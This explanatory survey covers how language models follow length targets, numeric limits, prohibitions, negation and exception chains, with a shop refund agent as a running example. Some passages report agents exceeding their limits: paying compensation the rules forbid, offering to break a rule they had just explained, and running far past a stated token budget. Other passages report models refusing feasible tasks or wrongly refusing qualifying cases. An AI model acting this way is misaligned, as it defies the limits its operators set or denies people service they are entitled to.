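He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, repeated each request five times to measure how much the length varied. One request was for a story of 100 sections and about 20,000 words. GPT-4o mini wrote 959 words on average, with a standard deviation of 326. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was far more consistent, writing two sections and about 176 words every time. A ranking based only on variation between runs would put Claude 3.5 Sonnet first, even though it fell further short of the requested length.

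The models in both studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how current models handle such targets. A user who needs 20,000 words can avoid the problem by requesting one section at a time and counting the words after each.

### Reasoning, counters and training

Reasoning models write out intermediate work before they answer, so they can draft a text, count its words and revise it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet do this. It helped somewhat with short targets but failed with long ones, where counting a draft word by word is itself a large task. Turning on thinking raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score for exact targets from 55.4 to 61.3. It made almost no difference to Qwen3-32B (57.6 and 57.8) and lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 48.4 to 44.0.

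Reasoning may partly explain GPT-5.5's strong results on exact counts, since Mao and Chen ran it with high thinking effort. But they didn't test it without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons before answering, met only 37.0% of exact word counts. The benefit probably depends on whether the model uses its reasoning to count.

*Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (Xie and Lee, 2025) prompts the model to write a number before every word, counting down from the target, and to stop at zero. A program then removes the numbers. The model no longer has to track a hidden total, because the last number it wrote shows how many words remain. With targets of 1 to 1,000 words, GPT-4.1 hit the exact count 1.9% of the time when simply asked to and 94.2% with the countdown.

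The countdown method requires the model to write a number for every word, and it lowered the quality of GPT-4.1's answers to a set of harder questions by almost a point on a ten-point scale. Having the model write a free draft first and then rewrite it with the countdown recovered much of the quality, but only 66.9% of those answers had the exact length. Some models also had trouble with the countdown. o4-mini hit the exact count 51.2% of the time with it, up from 41.6%, but its average error rose from 4% of the target to 48% because it sometimes refused or stopped after a few words.

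Models can meet length limits more accurately when a program does the counting. Xiao and colleagues pause the model at the end of each sentence, count the text so far with a program, and insert the total before the model continues. On summaries of government reports with targets of 100 to 400 words, Qwen3-8B came within ten words of the target 6.1% of the time without the counter and 47.5% of the time with it. For targets of 5 to 30 sentences, exact matches rose from 35.6% to 79.5%. Judged quality barely changed on these summaries, but on general questions the models sometimes gave worse answers in order to reach the required length. The remaining errors show that an accurate count isn't enough, since a model that has written 190 of 200 words still has to finish its point in ten.

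Training can improve length control without a counter. Zhang, Du and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. For a target of *c* words and an output of *L* words, the score was

max(0, 1 − |*L* − *c*| / *c*)

so 180 words for a target of 200 earned 0.9. They also trained the model to count the words in its own responses. On LIFEBench, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 53.8 to 70.9 with reinforcement learning alone and to 80.6 with both. Training only on counting hardly changed how well models met their targets, but it made the reinforcement learning that followed more effective. Imitating example texts of the right length lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score to 30.1, perhaps because the model never saw what a miss looked like.

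After the combined training, Qwen2.5-7B's outputs still missed their targets by 10.8% on average. This is partly because the scoring barely penalized small misses. An output of 199 words scored 0.995 against a target of 200, so the model had little to gain from adding the last word. Length training can also damage other skills. Reinforcement learning alone cut Llama 3.1 8B's IFEval score from 85.9 to 73.4, but with the counting task added, it fell only to 81.4.

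### Thresholds that govern actions

To apply the shop's $200 refund limit, the agent has to find the price and compare it with 200, rather than produce something of a given size. For a $1,000 cap on all refunds in a day, the agent also needs the total so far, including refunds that other agents have issued. The conversation with the customer won't contain that total.

Numeric limits don't appear to be unusually hard for coding agents. Huang, Que and colleagues found that twelve models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, complied with maximums and minimums in 79.4% of verdicts, compared with 76.0% for plain requirements and bans. A model judge contributed to most of these verdicts, so the small difference means little. Agents can break a threshold even when the arithmetic is easy. The airline agents that paid compensation despite five days' notice only had to compare five days with 72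 hours.

Limits on running totals cause more trouble. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on qwen3-coder-30B, an open model, 136 faulty programs to repair, four times each. In one condition, the system prompt stated a total budget of 1,532 tokens for the task, but nothing enforced it. The agent used an average of 9,281 tokens per run, about six times the budget, compared with 10,088 when the prompt didn't mention a budget. In 121 of the 544 runs with the stated budget, it continued until it reached a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens.

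Token use changed as soon as the harness enforced the cap by ending each run there. The agent then used about 600 tokens per run, but it also repaired fewer programs. Telling it about the enforced cap didn't help it use the tokens better. It repaired 57.9% of the programs when told about the cap and 60.7% when the prompt instead contained an irrelevant sentence of the same length, a difference that could easily be chance.

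The unenforced test was hard for the agent because the prompt stated the budget without ordering the agent to stop, and the agent couldn't see how much it had used. Nabi and colleagues showed the remaining budget at every turn only when the cap was enforced, and there it made no large difference to the number of repairs. It is still unknown whether a clear order to stop and a visible total would keep an agent within an unenforced budget, or whether a stronger model would do better.

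Some evidence suggests that stronger models also judge their spending badly. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five frontier agents estimate at each step how much more they would need to spend to finish a task, and warn the user if they were unlikely to finish. The agents were consistently too optimistic and kept spending on tasks that were likely to fail. More capable agents were only slightly better at this (a correlation of about 0.35).

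Such errors can be expensive. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents overran their budgets. An agent that retries a failing step for a few cents each time can run up a bill of thousands of dollars if nothing limits the total. The cases show the same failure in many independently developed systems, where each payment was small enough to pass any limit on a single action. They don't show how common overruns are, because Khan searched specifically for them.

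## Prohibitions and negation

A ban only requires a model to leave something out, while a word limit requires it to keep track of a total. If a shop tells a model "Do not mention Brewster's", referring to a competitor, one line of code can check every reply for the name. Models still break such bans, and people often conclude that the models don't understand the word "not".

This explanation confuses understanding a negated statement with obeying a prohibition. Understanding a negated statement means working out what it says, for example that a kettle described as "not dishwasher-safe" should be washed by hand. Obeying a prohibition means not doing what it forbids, such as writing "Brewster's". A model can understand a rule without obeying it, as the airline agent showed when it explained a rule and then offered to break it.

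### Understanding "not"

Early language models were bad at telling a sentence from its negation. *Thunder-NUBench* (Lee et al., 2025) cites studies that found this in BERT, a Google model from 2018, and in GPT-3. One likely reason is that these models learned what words mean from the contexts they appear in, and "good" and "not good" appear in similar contexts. Many tests of the time missed the problem because a model could ignore every "not" and still score well.

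Recent models still sometimes answer a negated question as if the negation were absent. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly, such as "What is the capital of Spain?", and inserted a negation to get "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid would then be correct. The eight models repeated their original answer in 37.4% (Gemma 3 27B) to 71.1% (Llama 3.1 8B) of cases. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 39.7% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52.0%. Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it.

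When Gemma 3 12B is asked what is not the capital of Spain, measurements inside the model suggest that the "not" has an effect even if the model wrongly answers "Madrid". The word weakens the model's retrieval of "Madrid" and promotes a favoured alternative of the same kind, such as "Paris", but both effects are weaker when the model answers wrongly. Yoon and colleagues then trained the model to make larger corrections where it had been more confident. On five benchmarks not used in training, the share of answers that changed rose from 46.9% to 85.0%.

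The meaning of a rule can also depend on which kind of "not" its author intended. Suppose an agent must refuse refunds for opened headphones that are not faulty, and a customer returns an opened pair with no fault recorded in the file. Under a closed-world reading, anything not recorded is false, so the headphones are not faulty and the agent refuses the refund. Under an open-world reading, whether they are faulty is unknown, so the agent should ask.

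*Not What You Meant* (2026) tested whether models could follow a specified reading of generated logic problems written in ordinary sentences. The strongest open model scored 59% to 74%, depending on the reading, and the weakest 31% to 67%. Changing the order of the rules also affected the results of all the open models, even though it made no logical difference. Two frontier models scored 100% on the main set of problems, so a shop that uses a strong model has good reason to state what the agent should assume in cases the file doesn't cover.

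The form of a question can also distort a test of understanding. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), 25 of 29 models did better with negation in a prefix, as in "improbable", than with the separate word "not". Accuracy fell close to chance on questions beginning "Does it not follow that", which can sound like a request for agreement. "Does this customer qualify?" is therefore a better test of whether a model has understood the refund rule than "Does this customer not qualify?"

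### Agreeing that someone should not act

The Negation Sensitivity Index measures whether a model's moral judgment changes when a proposal becomes a prohibition. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford his daughter's surgery and has the chance to rob a store. Each model had to agree or disagree with "He should rob the store" or, in a separate run, "He should not rob the store". Elkins and Chun counted agreement with the first sentence, or disagreement with the second, as endorsing the robbery.

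The index is the highest endorsement rate across four wordings minus the lowest, so 0 means the wording made no difference and 1 means a complete reversal. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest scores, both 0.18, while Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 1B had the highest, both 0.86. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71. Grok 4.1 scored 0.47 without reasoning and 0.20 with it. Two of the four wordings also add a goal and a condition ("save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store"), so the index doesn't isolate the effect of "not".

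A tendency to answer "disagree" can explain the most alarming result. Four small open models appeared to endorse the proposed actions 24% of the time when the sentence used "should" and 77% of the time when it used "should not". The second figure is how often they disagreed with the "should not" sentences, but they also disagreed with 76% of the "should" sentences. A model that disagreed about three quarters of the time, whatever the proposal, would produce both figures.

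Human reviewers confirmed that the count overstates approval. They read 198 responses, including 102 counted as endorsements, and judged that 39 of the 102 did not endorse the action. In 25 of those 39, the model's written reasoning opposed it. The format may have contributed to these contradictions, because the model had to give its verdict before its reasons.

Elkins and Chun say they didn't test whether models obey prohibitions, so a high index isn't evidence that a model will ignore a ban in its system prompt. Someone who wants a model's opinion on a dilemma should still ask in both forms and compare the answers.

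### What the "not" applies to

A reader who understands "not" must still decide how much of the sentence it covers, which linguists call its scope. "Do not mention price and delivery" has two readings. Let *P* stand for "the reply mentions price" and *D* for "the reply mentions delivery".

| Reply mentions | Not both: ¬(*P* ∧ *D*) | Neither: ¬*P* ∧ ¬*D* |
|---|---|---|
| Neither topic | Pass | Pass |
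| Price only | Pass | Fail |
| Delivery only | Pass | Fail |
| Both topics | Fail | Fail |

The shop almost certainly means the right-hand column, as most readers would guess, but a literal translation into logic gives the left-hand one. "Do not mention price or delivery" is safer, because denying "*P* or *D*" denies each part.

"And" causes worse trouble when it joins two actions. "Do not argue with the customer and offer a discount" might require a discount or forbid one. *Symbolic Informalization* (2026), a paper on turning formal mathematics into readable sentences, finds the same ambiguity in "it is not the case that n is odd and n is prime". It recommends attaching the negation to the part it denies, as in "n is not odd and n is prime". For the discount instruction, this would mean writing two sentences: "Offer a discount. Do not argue with the customer."

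"Only" implies a prohibition whose scope depends on what the word modifies. "Only mention the price in the last line" could mean that the price may not appear anywhere else, or that the last line may not contain anything else. It also leaves open whether the reply has to mention the price at all. "Give the price once, in the last line, and nowhere else" requires the price and restricts it to the last line. A separate instruction can say whether that line may contain other text.

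"All" combined with "not" can leave a rule too weak to apply. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) distinguishes "Every man didn't win", which it takes to mean that nobody won, from "Some man didn't win". Many English speakers could hear the first sentence either way, and "All opened items are not refundable" has the same problem. With *O* for "opened" and *R* for "refundable", the two readings are

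none are refundable: ∀*x* (*O*(*x*) → ¬*R*(*x*))

not all are refundable: ∃*x* (*O*(*x*) ∧ ¬*R*(*x*))

where ∀*x* means "for every item" and ∃*x* means "for at least one item". The first formula decides every case involving an opened item. The second only says that a non-refundable opened item exists somewhere, so an agent can't use it to decide about the headphones in front of it. "No opened item is refundable" has only the first meaning.

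Smaller models do make mistakes about scope. So et al. gave models a sentence and asked them to choose the option that negated the whole of it. For "He submitted the report and attended the meeting", one wrong option would be "He submitted the report and did not attend the meeting", which negates only the second half. Without worked examples, Llama 3.1 8B chose wrongly 46% to 54% of the time, depending on the test format. In over 70% of its errors, it chose an option that put the negation in the wrong part of the sentence. Training on other sentences and their negations cut the error rate to between 21% and 36%. Some people who took the test also found the distinctions difficult.

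A model's measured grasp of negation depends heavily on the answer format. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, gave Qwen3-4B ten examples and then asked it to identify the words within the scope of a "not". It was right 76.0% of the time when it copied out the words and 69.8% when it put brackets around them. It scored 32.6% when it had to give only the last word in the scope, and zero when it had to label every token with a 0 or a 1. All four formats require the same knowledge of scope, so a low score may reflect an awkward format rather than a poor grasp of negation.

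Double negatives are another risk. *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions* (2025) found that three of the models it tested struggled to distinguish double negatives from single ones. A rule such as "do not fail to refuse gift cards" should be written as "refuse gift cards".

### When the forbidden word is the obvious answer

The most detailed evidence on whether models obey prohibitions comes from *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026), a study of one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Rana assembled 2,500 prompts that each have one obvious single-word answer, such as "The capital of France is" or "Spill the", and asked the model to answer each with exactly one English word, both with and without a ban on the obvious answer, such as "Paris". Rana drew 16 answers per prompt under the ban, or 40,000 in all, and counted a violation whenever the forbidden word appeared.

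Some words are much harder to avoid than others. Rana measures this with semantic pressure, *P*₀, which is the probability that the first word of the answer is the target word when nothing forbids it:

*P*₀ = Σᵥ *P*(*v*) · *P*(end | *v*)

Here *v* stands for each way of writing the word, such as "Paris", "paris" and "PARIS". *P*(*v*) is the probability that the answer begins with *v*, and *P*(end | *v*) is the probability that the word ends there, so that "Parisian" doesn't count.

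The forbidden word appeared more often as the pressure rose.

| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Answers containing the forbidden word |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 43.9% |

Rana fitted a curve to the 40,000 answers:

violation = σ(−2.95 + 2.76·*P*₀), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

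The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. At *P*₀ = 0.1, the sum in the brackets is −2.95 + 0.276 = −2.674, which gives a violation rate of about 6%. At *P*₀ = 0.9, the sum is −2.95 + 2.484 = −0.466, and the rate is about 39%. Even then, the ban more than halves how often the model says the word, which would otherwise be 90% of the time. But a shop that tested its ban only on questions with low pressure would badly underestimate how often it fails on the others.

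The curve can give a rough idea of how many of 1,000 similar questions will produce the forbidden word, but not which ones. Results varied widely among prompts with the same pressure, and pressure explained only a modest part of whether an answer broke the ban (a pseudo-*R*² of 0.165, where 1 would be perfect prediction).

### Where the ban takes effect in the model

Qwen2.5-7B processes each token through 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, each adjusting the values from the one before. Rana estimated what the model would have output if it had stopped after a given layer. Up to layer 21, the forbidden word had almost no probability, with or without the ban. Between layers 22 and 27, its probability rose and began to differ between prompts where the ban worked and prompts where it failed. For this comparison, the ban failed if the answer contained the forbidden word when the model always chose the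 most likely next token.

Without the ban, the word's average probability in the last layer was nearly the same for high-pressure prompts that would later fail (0.94) and those that would succeed (0.93). With the ban, it fell to 0.22 in the successes but only to 0.86 in the failures.

In these layers, feed-forward networks, which process each position in the text separately, push towards the forbidden word. Attention, which can draw on the ban earlier in the prompt, pushes slightly against it. Both effects are measured in logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. At the last layer, for high-pressure prompts under the ban, the feed-forward push towards the word was stronger in failures than in successes (12.4 versus 9.7), and the attention push against it was weaker (−0.8 versus −1.2).

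To check that the ban takes effect in the late layers, Rana reran 250 of the prompts with the ban, but replaced the internal values at one layer with those from the run without it. Replacing early layers changed almost nothing. Where the ban had worked, replacing the last layer raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.38, undoing much of the ban's effect. Where it had failed, replacing late layers lowered the probability by as much as 0.15, which means the ban had made the word more likely in those cases.

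### Why priming explains only some failures

That last result supports the popular explanation that models use banned words because naming a word primes them to say it, just as people told not to think of a white bear can't stop thinking of one. If priming is responsible, the word should be more likely with the ban than without it. Rana found this in 27.2% of the 624 failures, but also in 12.8% of the 1,876 successes, where the model avoided the word.

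In another 39.9% of failures, the ban lowered the word's probability by more than 0.1, but not enough. In the remaining 32.9%, it made little difference. Most failures are therefore due to weak suppression, not priming. At high pressure, the ban lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 in successes and 0.19 in failures. Some of that gap is inevitable, because a prompt counts as a failure only if the word remained likely.

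Priming matters most for words the model was already unlikely to say. In the 62 failures with a pressure below 0.2, the ban raised the word's probability by an average of 0.41. The 250 reruns drew equally on all five pressure ranges, so they included a larger share of these unusual failures than the full set. This may be why the ban seemed to backfire on average in the failures.

The model gave more attention to the forbidden word in the instruction than to the words "Do not" in 89.6% of failures and 92.6% of successes, so this measure is also not a useful sign of priming. Rana also corrected several errors in the first version of the paper and reran everything, so figures quoted from that version are out of date.

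Other studies disagree about how strong the white-bear effect is. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) reports that models became more likely to produce a word after an instruction not to mention it, especially when related but distracting material followed. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that a forbidden concept was much easier to detect in the models' internal values than a concept the prompt hadn't mentioned, but harder to detect than one mentioned without a ban. Both findings fit Rana's mixture of failures. A ban leaves traces of the word in the model, and occasionally those traces are enough to make the model produce it.

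All of Rana's figures come from a single model with 7 billion parameters, and a larger or newer one could have a much flatter curve. The task is also unusually hard, because "The capital of France is" has no good one-word completion except "Paris". The model must either break the ban or give a wrong or odd answer, whereas a shop assistant who can't name Brewster's can always say "another shop".

### Bans in longer answers

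The party game Taboo gives the model that kind of freedom. A player describes a word so that others can guess it, without using any of the related words on a list. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two small open models write descriptions for 194 cards from the Italian edition, using up to 30 words for each. The instruction also banned any word with the same root as a forbidden one.

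| Model | Clean descriptions without the ban | With the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0% | 91.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | 24.7% | 72.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, reasoning | not comparable | 97.4% |

The first column shows that without the bans, Gemma 3 4B would have used a forbidden word on about two thirds of the cards. With them, it broke the rules on fewer than one card in ten. Qwen2.5-7B gave the forbidden word on 438 of Rana's 903 high-pressure prompts, even when it always chose the most likely token. The comparison is loose because the models and languages differ, but having 30 words to work with probably helped Gemma a good deal.

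Switching off reasoning reduced gpt-oss-20b's compliance by 25 percentage points. Reasoning could plausibly help this much, since the model can catch a forbidden word in its draft, but the two runs also differed in other ways. With reasoning, the model could write up to 2,048 tokens instead of 80, and the researchers applied a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. In common software this penalty also covers tokens in the prompt, where the forbidden words were listed, so it may have suppressed those exact words directly. That would fit the finding that, with reasoning, the model broke the rules only with related forms of the forbidden words, never the words themselves. A run without reasoning but with the same penalty would show how much of the gain came from reasoning.

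People sometimes break these bans too. When eight human players described cards, 97.5% of their carefully written descriptions avoided all the forbidden words and related forms, compared with 82.1% of their spontaneous ones. The models' descriptions were harder to understand. Human players guessed the word from 23.4% of the descriptions that models wrote under the written ban, but from at least 85% of those that other people wrote. This comparison is approximate because the cards differed and the spontaneous game let players refine their clues.

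Candussio and colleagues also tried blocking the forbidden words as the model wrote. One method raised Gemma's score to 98.5% and another raised it to 96.4%, and people guessed more of the words (38.1% across the models). But a crude block can remove far too much. When one card forbade the exclamation "per la miseria", the program blocked 2,171 tokens, including the Italian words for "for" and "the".

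A checker can also count a refusal as a violation. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* sorted the failures of 15 models on instructions to avoid a letter of the alphabet. GPT-5.5 had 58 failures, but in 50 of them it said the task was impossible and used the letter in its explanation. Claude Opus 4.7 had 146 failures: 72 genuine violations, 28 refusals, and 46 cases where it restated the rule with the forbidden letter in it. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, 566 of 628 failures were genuine violations. A shop that tells its agent not to mention Brewster's would have the same problem with the reply "I'm afraid I can't discuss Brewster's". The shop should specify in the instruction whether that reply counts as a violation, and preferably give the agent a sentence to use instead.

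### Bans that go against habit

Some bans are hard because they forbid something that training has encouraged. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, that ask models to depart from such habits. Two of the eight question types are mainly prohibitions. One asks for code without comments. The other bans familiar formatting, for example by asking for ten pieces of fitness advice without a list or separate paragraphs. The remaining types include requests for deliberate spelling mistakes and wrong answers, so the overall score doesn't measure how well models obey bans.

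These are some of the English scores for the two types, under the labels in the paper. Language models acted as judges.

| Model | "Code without Comments" | "Counter-Conventional Formatting" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 83.7% | 72.7% |
| o3 (high) | 82.9% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.6% | 56.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | 80.1% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 79.7% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3-235B (no thinking) | 85.4% | 21.7% |

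The paper lists 99 English questions about code comments and 41 about formatting, but the scores in the first column work out as exact fractions with a denominator of 41, and those in the second with a denominator of 99. Either the question counts or the column labels must be swapped.

Whichever is correct, the word "not" can't be the whole difficulty, because both columns measure prohibitions and their scores differ greatly. Reasoning didn't help Qwen3-235B with the easier type, but it raised the score on the harder one by 36 points. An ordinary instruction-following test wouldn't reveal this weakness. In an earlier version of *Inverse IFEval* (2025), Qwen3-235B without thinking ranked fifth on IFEval and fifteenth on the new questions. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have lost some of the habits.

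Coding rules show a similar pattern. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that models followed more than 99% of the constraints that matched their usual way of writing code, and that compliance was 9.3 percentage points lower for constraints that went against it. Making the constraints more compact or more verbose didn't change this. Harness-IF also measured a drop, though a smaller one, when a rule went against a coding agent's default behaviour.

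### Saying what to do instead

Developers commonly advise against negative instructions. OpenAI recommends on a help page, "Instead of just saying what not to do, say what to do instead." Its example of what to avoid is a support prompt that tells the agent in capital letters not to ask for a username or password. *Claude 4 Prompt Engineering Best Practices*, a copy of Anthropic's guidance for an earlier generation of models, similarly recommends replacing "Do not use Markdown in your response" with a description of the format the user wants. OpenAI's 2026 guide for ordinary users, according to The Decoder, also tells people to start with what they want and add rules only where they need them.

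Telling a model what to do, rather than only what to avoid, is sensible because a ban on lists doesn't specify what to write in their place, but there is little direct evidence that it helps. *Compact Constraint Encoding* suggests that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y", but it mainly compared usual and unusual ways of writing code, and it didn't test whether adding "use Z instead" helps. Rana recommends wordings that don't name the forbidden word, but didn't test them either. Even if they prevented priming completely, they would address only about a quarter of the failures of the model Rana studied. The closest controlled comparison is Zhan and colleagues' test of word counts, which is evidence against a convoluted negative ("no length other than N words"), not against a plain "do not".

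Restating a ban as a positive instruction can also change the constraint, because the two are equivalent only if they permit exactly the same outputs. Rana suggests replacing "Do not say Paris" with "Do not mention any cities" or "Use only general geographic terms", but both also forbid London. "Write in plain paragraphs" excludes a plain-text poem, which "Do not use Markdown" allows. Such replacements may be acceptable if the writer doesn't mind losing the extra options, but a checker for the original ban will not detect the loss.

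A prohibition has an exact positive equivalent when an agent has only two options. If the agent must either grant or refuse a refund, "Never refund gift cards" and "Refuse every refund request for a gift card" permit the same actions. If it can also pass the request to a colleague, the two instructions differ because only the first lets it do so.

Many bans have no useful positive equivalent. If a shop's agent must not name Brewster's, a competitor, the huge range of allowed replies has only the absence of that name in common. Replacing the ban with "Discuss only our own products" would stop the agent from explaining how to post a parcel, and some models might still consider "cheaper than Brewster's" a remark about the shop's own kettle. Bans on revealing a customer's address or deleting a file are also hard to replace with a positive instruction.

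*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), a position paper, argues that prohibitions are easier to specify than preferences because each one is separate and checkable. The usual advice overlooks this advantage, which holds for a ban on naming a competitor because a program can search for the name. The paper also claims that one could in principle list enough prohibitions that almost any response obeying them would be acceptable. That seems too optimistic for a customer-service agent, whose reply could obey every prohibition without helping the customer.

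A ban and a positive instruction can also work together. OpenAI advises giving a positive instruction "instead of *just*" stating the ban, so the ban can stay. The shop might write "Do not name other retailers. If a customer asks about one, say that you can only help with our own products." The first sentence preserves the exact constraint, and the second gives the model something to say when the natural answer would be a forbidden name. The Claude 4 guide keeps a ban on ellipses but improves "NEVER use ellipses" by explaining that a text-to-speech program will read the response aloud and can't pronounce them.

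To find out whether any of these wordings works, the shop should first run its test questions without the ban, as Harness-IF did with its rules. It should keep the questions that lead the model to name a competitor, such as "Is this cheaper at Brewster's?" or "Who else sells this kettle?" It can then compare the plain ban, the positive version and the combination on those questions.

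## Exceptions and nested conditions

Most business rules are less absolute than a ban on one word. The shop already refuses opened items "unless they are faulty", and a fuller policy might limit that exception with another.

### What "if" and "unless" leave open

An if-then rule specifies a result only for cases that meet its condition. "If the item is a gift card, refuse the refund" doesn't determine whether other items can be refunded. Readers often assume that the opposite result applies to all other cases. A customer who reads "You can have a refund if the item is faulty" will probably conclude that working items don't qualify, but strictly that requires "only if". A writer who means to cover both cases can write "Refund faulty items. Refuse all others."

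"Unless" leaves a similar gap. "Refuse opened items unless they are faulty" has a weak reading and a strong one:

weak: (*o* ∧ ¬*f*) → refuse

strong: the weak rule, plus (*o* ∧ *f*) → refund

Here *o* and *f* again stand for "is opened" and "is faulty", and → means "if … then". On both readings the agent refuses opened headphones that work. If the headphones are broken, the weak reading only lifts the ban, so the agent could still refuse them without breaking the rule. The shop intends something in between, because a fault removes the objection to an opened item but the limits on price and time still apply. "Except" is ambiguous in the same way, since "We refund everything except gift cards" could mean that staff must refuse gift cards or that they may decide for themselves.

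### A chain of three exceptions

Suppose the shop also sells clearance stock "as seen", which means that the buyer accepts any defects. Leaving aside prices, dates and gift cards, it might write: "Refund any item, unless the customer has opened it, unless it is faulty, unless we sold it as seen." This is an exception chain, a rule in which a later exception can override an earlier one. An unopened item qualifies for a refund. Opening it removes the refund, a fault restores it, and a clearance sale removes it again. With *s* for "sold as seen",

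refund = ¬*o* ∨ (*f* ∧ ¬*s*)

The table compares the full rule with the decisions of two agents that have lost part of it.

| Opened | Faulty | Sold as seen | Full rule | Agent without the clearance exception | Agent without the clearance and fault exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Refund | Refund | Refund |
| No | No | Yes | Refund | Refund | Refund |
| No | Yes | No | Refund | Refund | Refund |
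| No | Yes | Yes | Refund | Refund | Refund |
| Yes | No | No | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Yes | No | Yes | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Yes | Yes | No | Refund | Refund | **Refuse (wrong)** |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Refuse | **Refund (wrong)** | Refuse |

An agent that has lost only the clearance exception fails in just the last of the eight rows, where it refunds an opened, faulty item that the shop sold as seen. An agent that has also lost the fault exception gets that row right by accident, because the two missing reversals cancel out, but it fails in a different row by refusing a customer who is owed a refund. A test that used only the last row would give full marks to the agent that has lost both exceptions.

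A reader could also attach "unless we sold it as seen" to the whole rule instead of to the fault exception. The shop would then refuse unopened clearance items too, which changes two more rows. Naming the cases is safer: "Refund unopened items. Refund an opened item only if it is faulty and we did not sell it as seen."

In ordinary logic, adding a fact never removes a conclusion. A clerk who has refused an opened item and then learns that it is faulty has to withdraw the refusal. Defeasible logic is a formal account of rules that work this way. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, describe it as the formal treatment of exception chains and credit it to Raymond Reiter, although Reiter's 1980 paper set out a related system, default logic. Donald Nute later developed defeasible logic itself. The shop's chain becomes four rules:

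*r*₁: any item ⇒ refund

*r*₂: opened ⇒ refuse

*r*₃: opened and faulty ⇒ refund

*r*₄: opened, faulty and sold as seen ⇒ refuse

The arrow ⇒ means "normally leads to", and a separate list of priorities settles conflicts: *r*₂ beats *r*₁, *r*₃ beats *r*₂, and *r*₄ beats *r*₃. A conclusion stands if some rule for it applies and every applicable rule against it loses to an applicable rule for it. For opened, faulty headphones at full price, *r*₃ supports a refund and beats *r*₂, so the refund stands. If the shop had set no priority between *r*₂ and *r*₃, neither conclusion would stand. "Unless" supplies that priority in a single sentence, whereas an agent told "Never refund opened items. Always refund faulty items." has to guess which rule wins or ask.

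### Seven cases that failed every time

Simpson, Kozak and Doake tested whether language models can apply such chains. All three work for Aethis, a company developing a rival method in which software runs the rules as code, so they have a commercial interest in finding that models are unreliable. They published their scenarios, prompts and results, so others can check the figures.

The test has 225 scenarios in four domains. Two cover real requirements for British citizenship: knowledge of life in the UK (56 scenarios) and English (43). The others are an invented law on certifying spacecraft crews (68) and an invented construction insurance policy (58). Each model received the text of the rules and the facts of a case, and decided whether the applicant or claim qualified. The verdict was the majority answer from three runs. Not every model took every part.

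The citizenship requirements offer several alternative routes but no nested exceptions, and the frontier models tested on them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, made no mistakes. The spacecraft law does have nested exceptions. Crew members need 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, but not on orbital missions, and anyone with at least 1,000 hours is always exempt. With *q* for meeting the basic requirement, *a* for being 60 or over, *m* for an orbital mission and *v* for having 1,000 hours,

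ready = *q* ∨ (*a* ∧ ¬*m*) ∨ *v*

The last exception here overrides everything before it, so losing it does more damage than in the shop's chain. Without it, a veteran pilot who has no licence would be wrongly refused in three of the four combinations of age and mission.

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios right. All seven errors were wrongful refusals. It refused a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours in every run, and a 22-year-old with 1,001. Simpson and colleagues conclude that most of the models treated the veterans' exemption as if it depended on age. That doesn't explain why Opus also refused a 60-year-old with 999 hours and a licence who was going into orbit. This person met the basic requirement and needed no exemption, so Opus may have treated the loss of the age exemption as a disqualification.

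Simpson and colleagues ran each of the seven scenarios ten more times, and Opus got all 70 attempts wrong, so the earlier errors were not bad luck. If the chance of success on each attempt was *p*, the chance of 70 failures in a row was (1 − *p*)⁷⁰, which is below 5% when *p* exceeds 4.2%. Taking the majority answer from several attempts would therefore not have helped.

Nor did a better prompt. The researchers told the model to evaluate each exemption independently and warned it about exception chains.

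| Claude Opus 4.6, 68 spacecraft scenarios | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful approvals | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 7 | 0 | 61 (89.7%) |
| Improved prompt | 4 | 20 | 44 (64.7%) |

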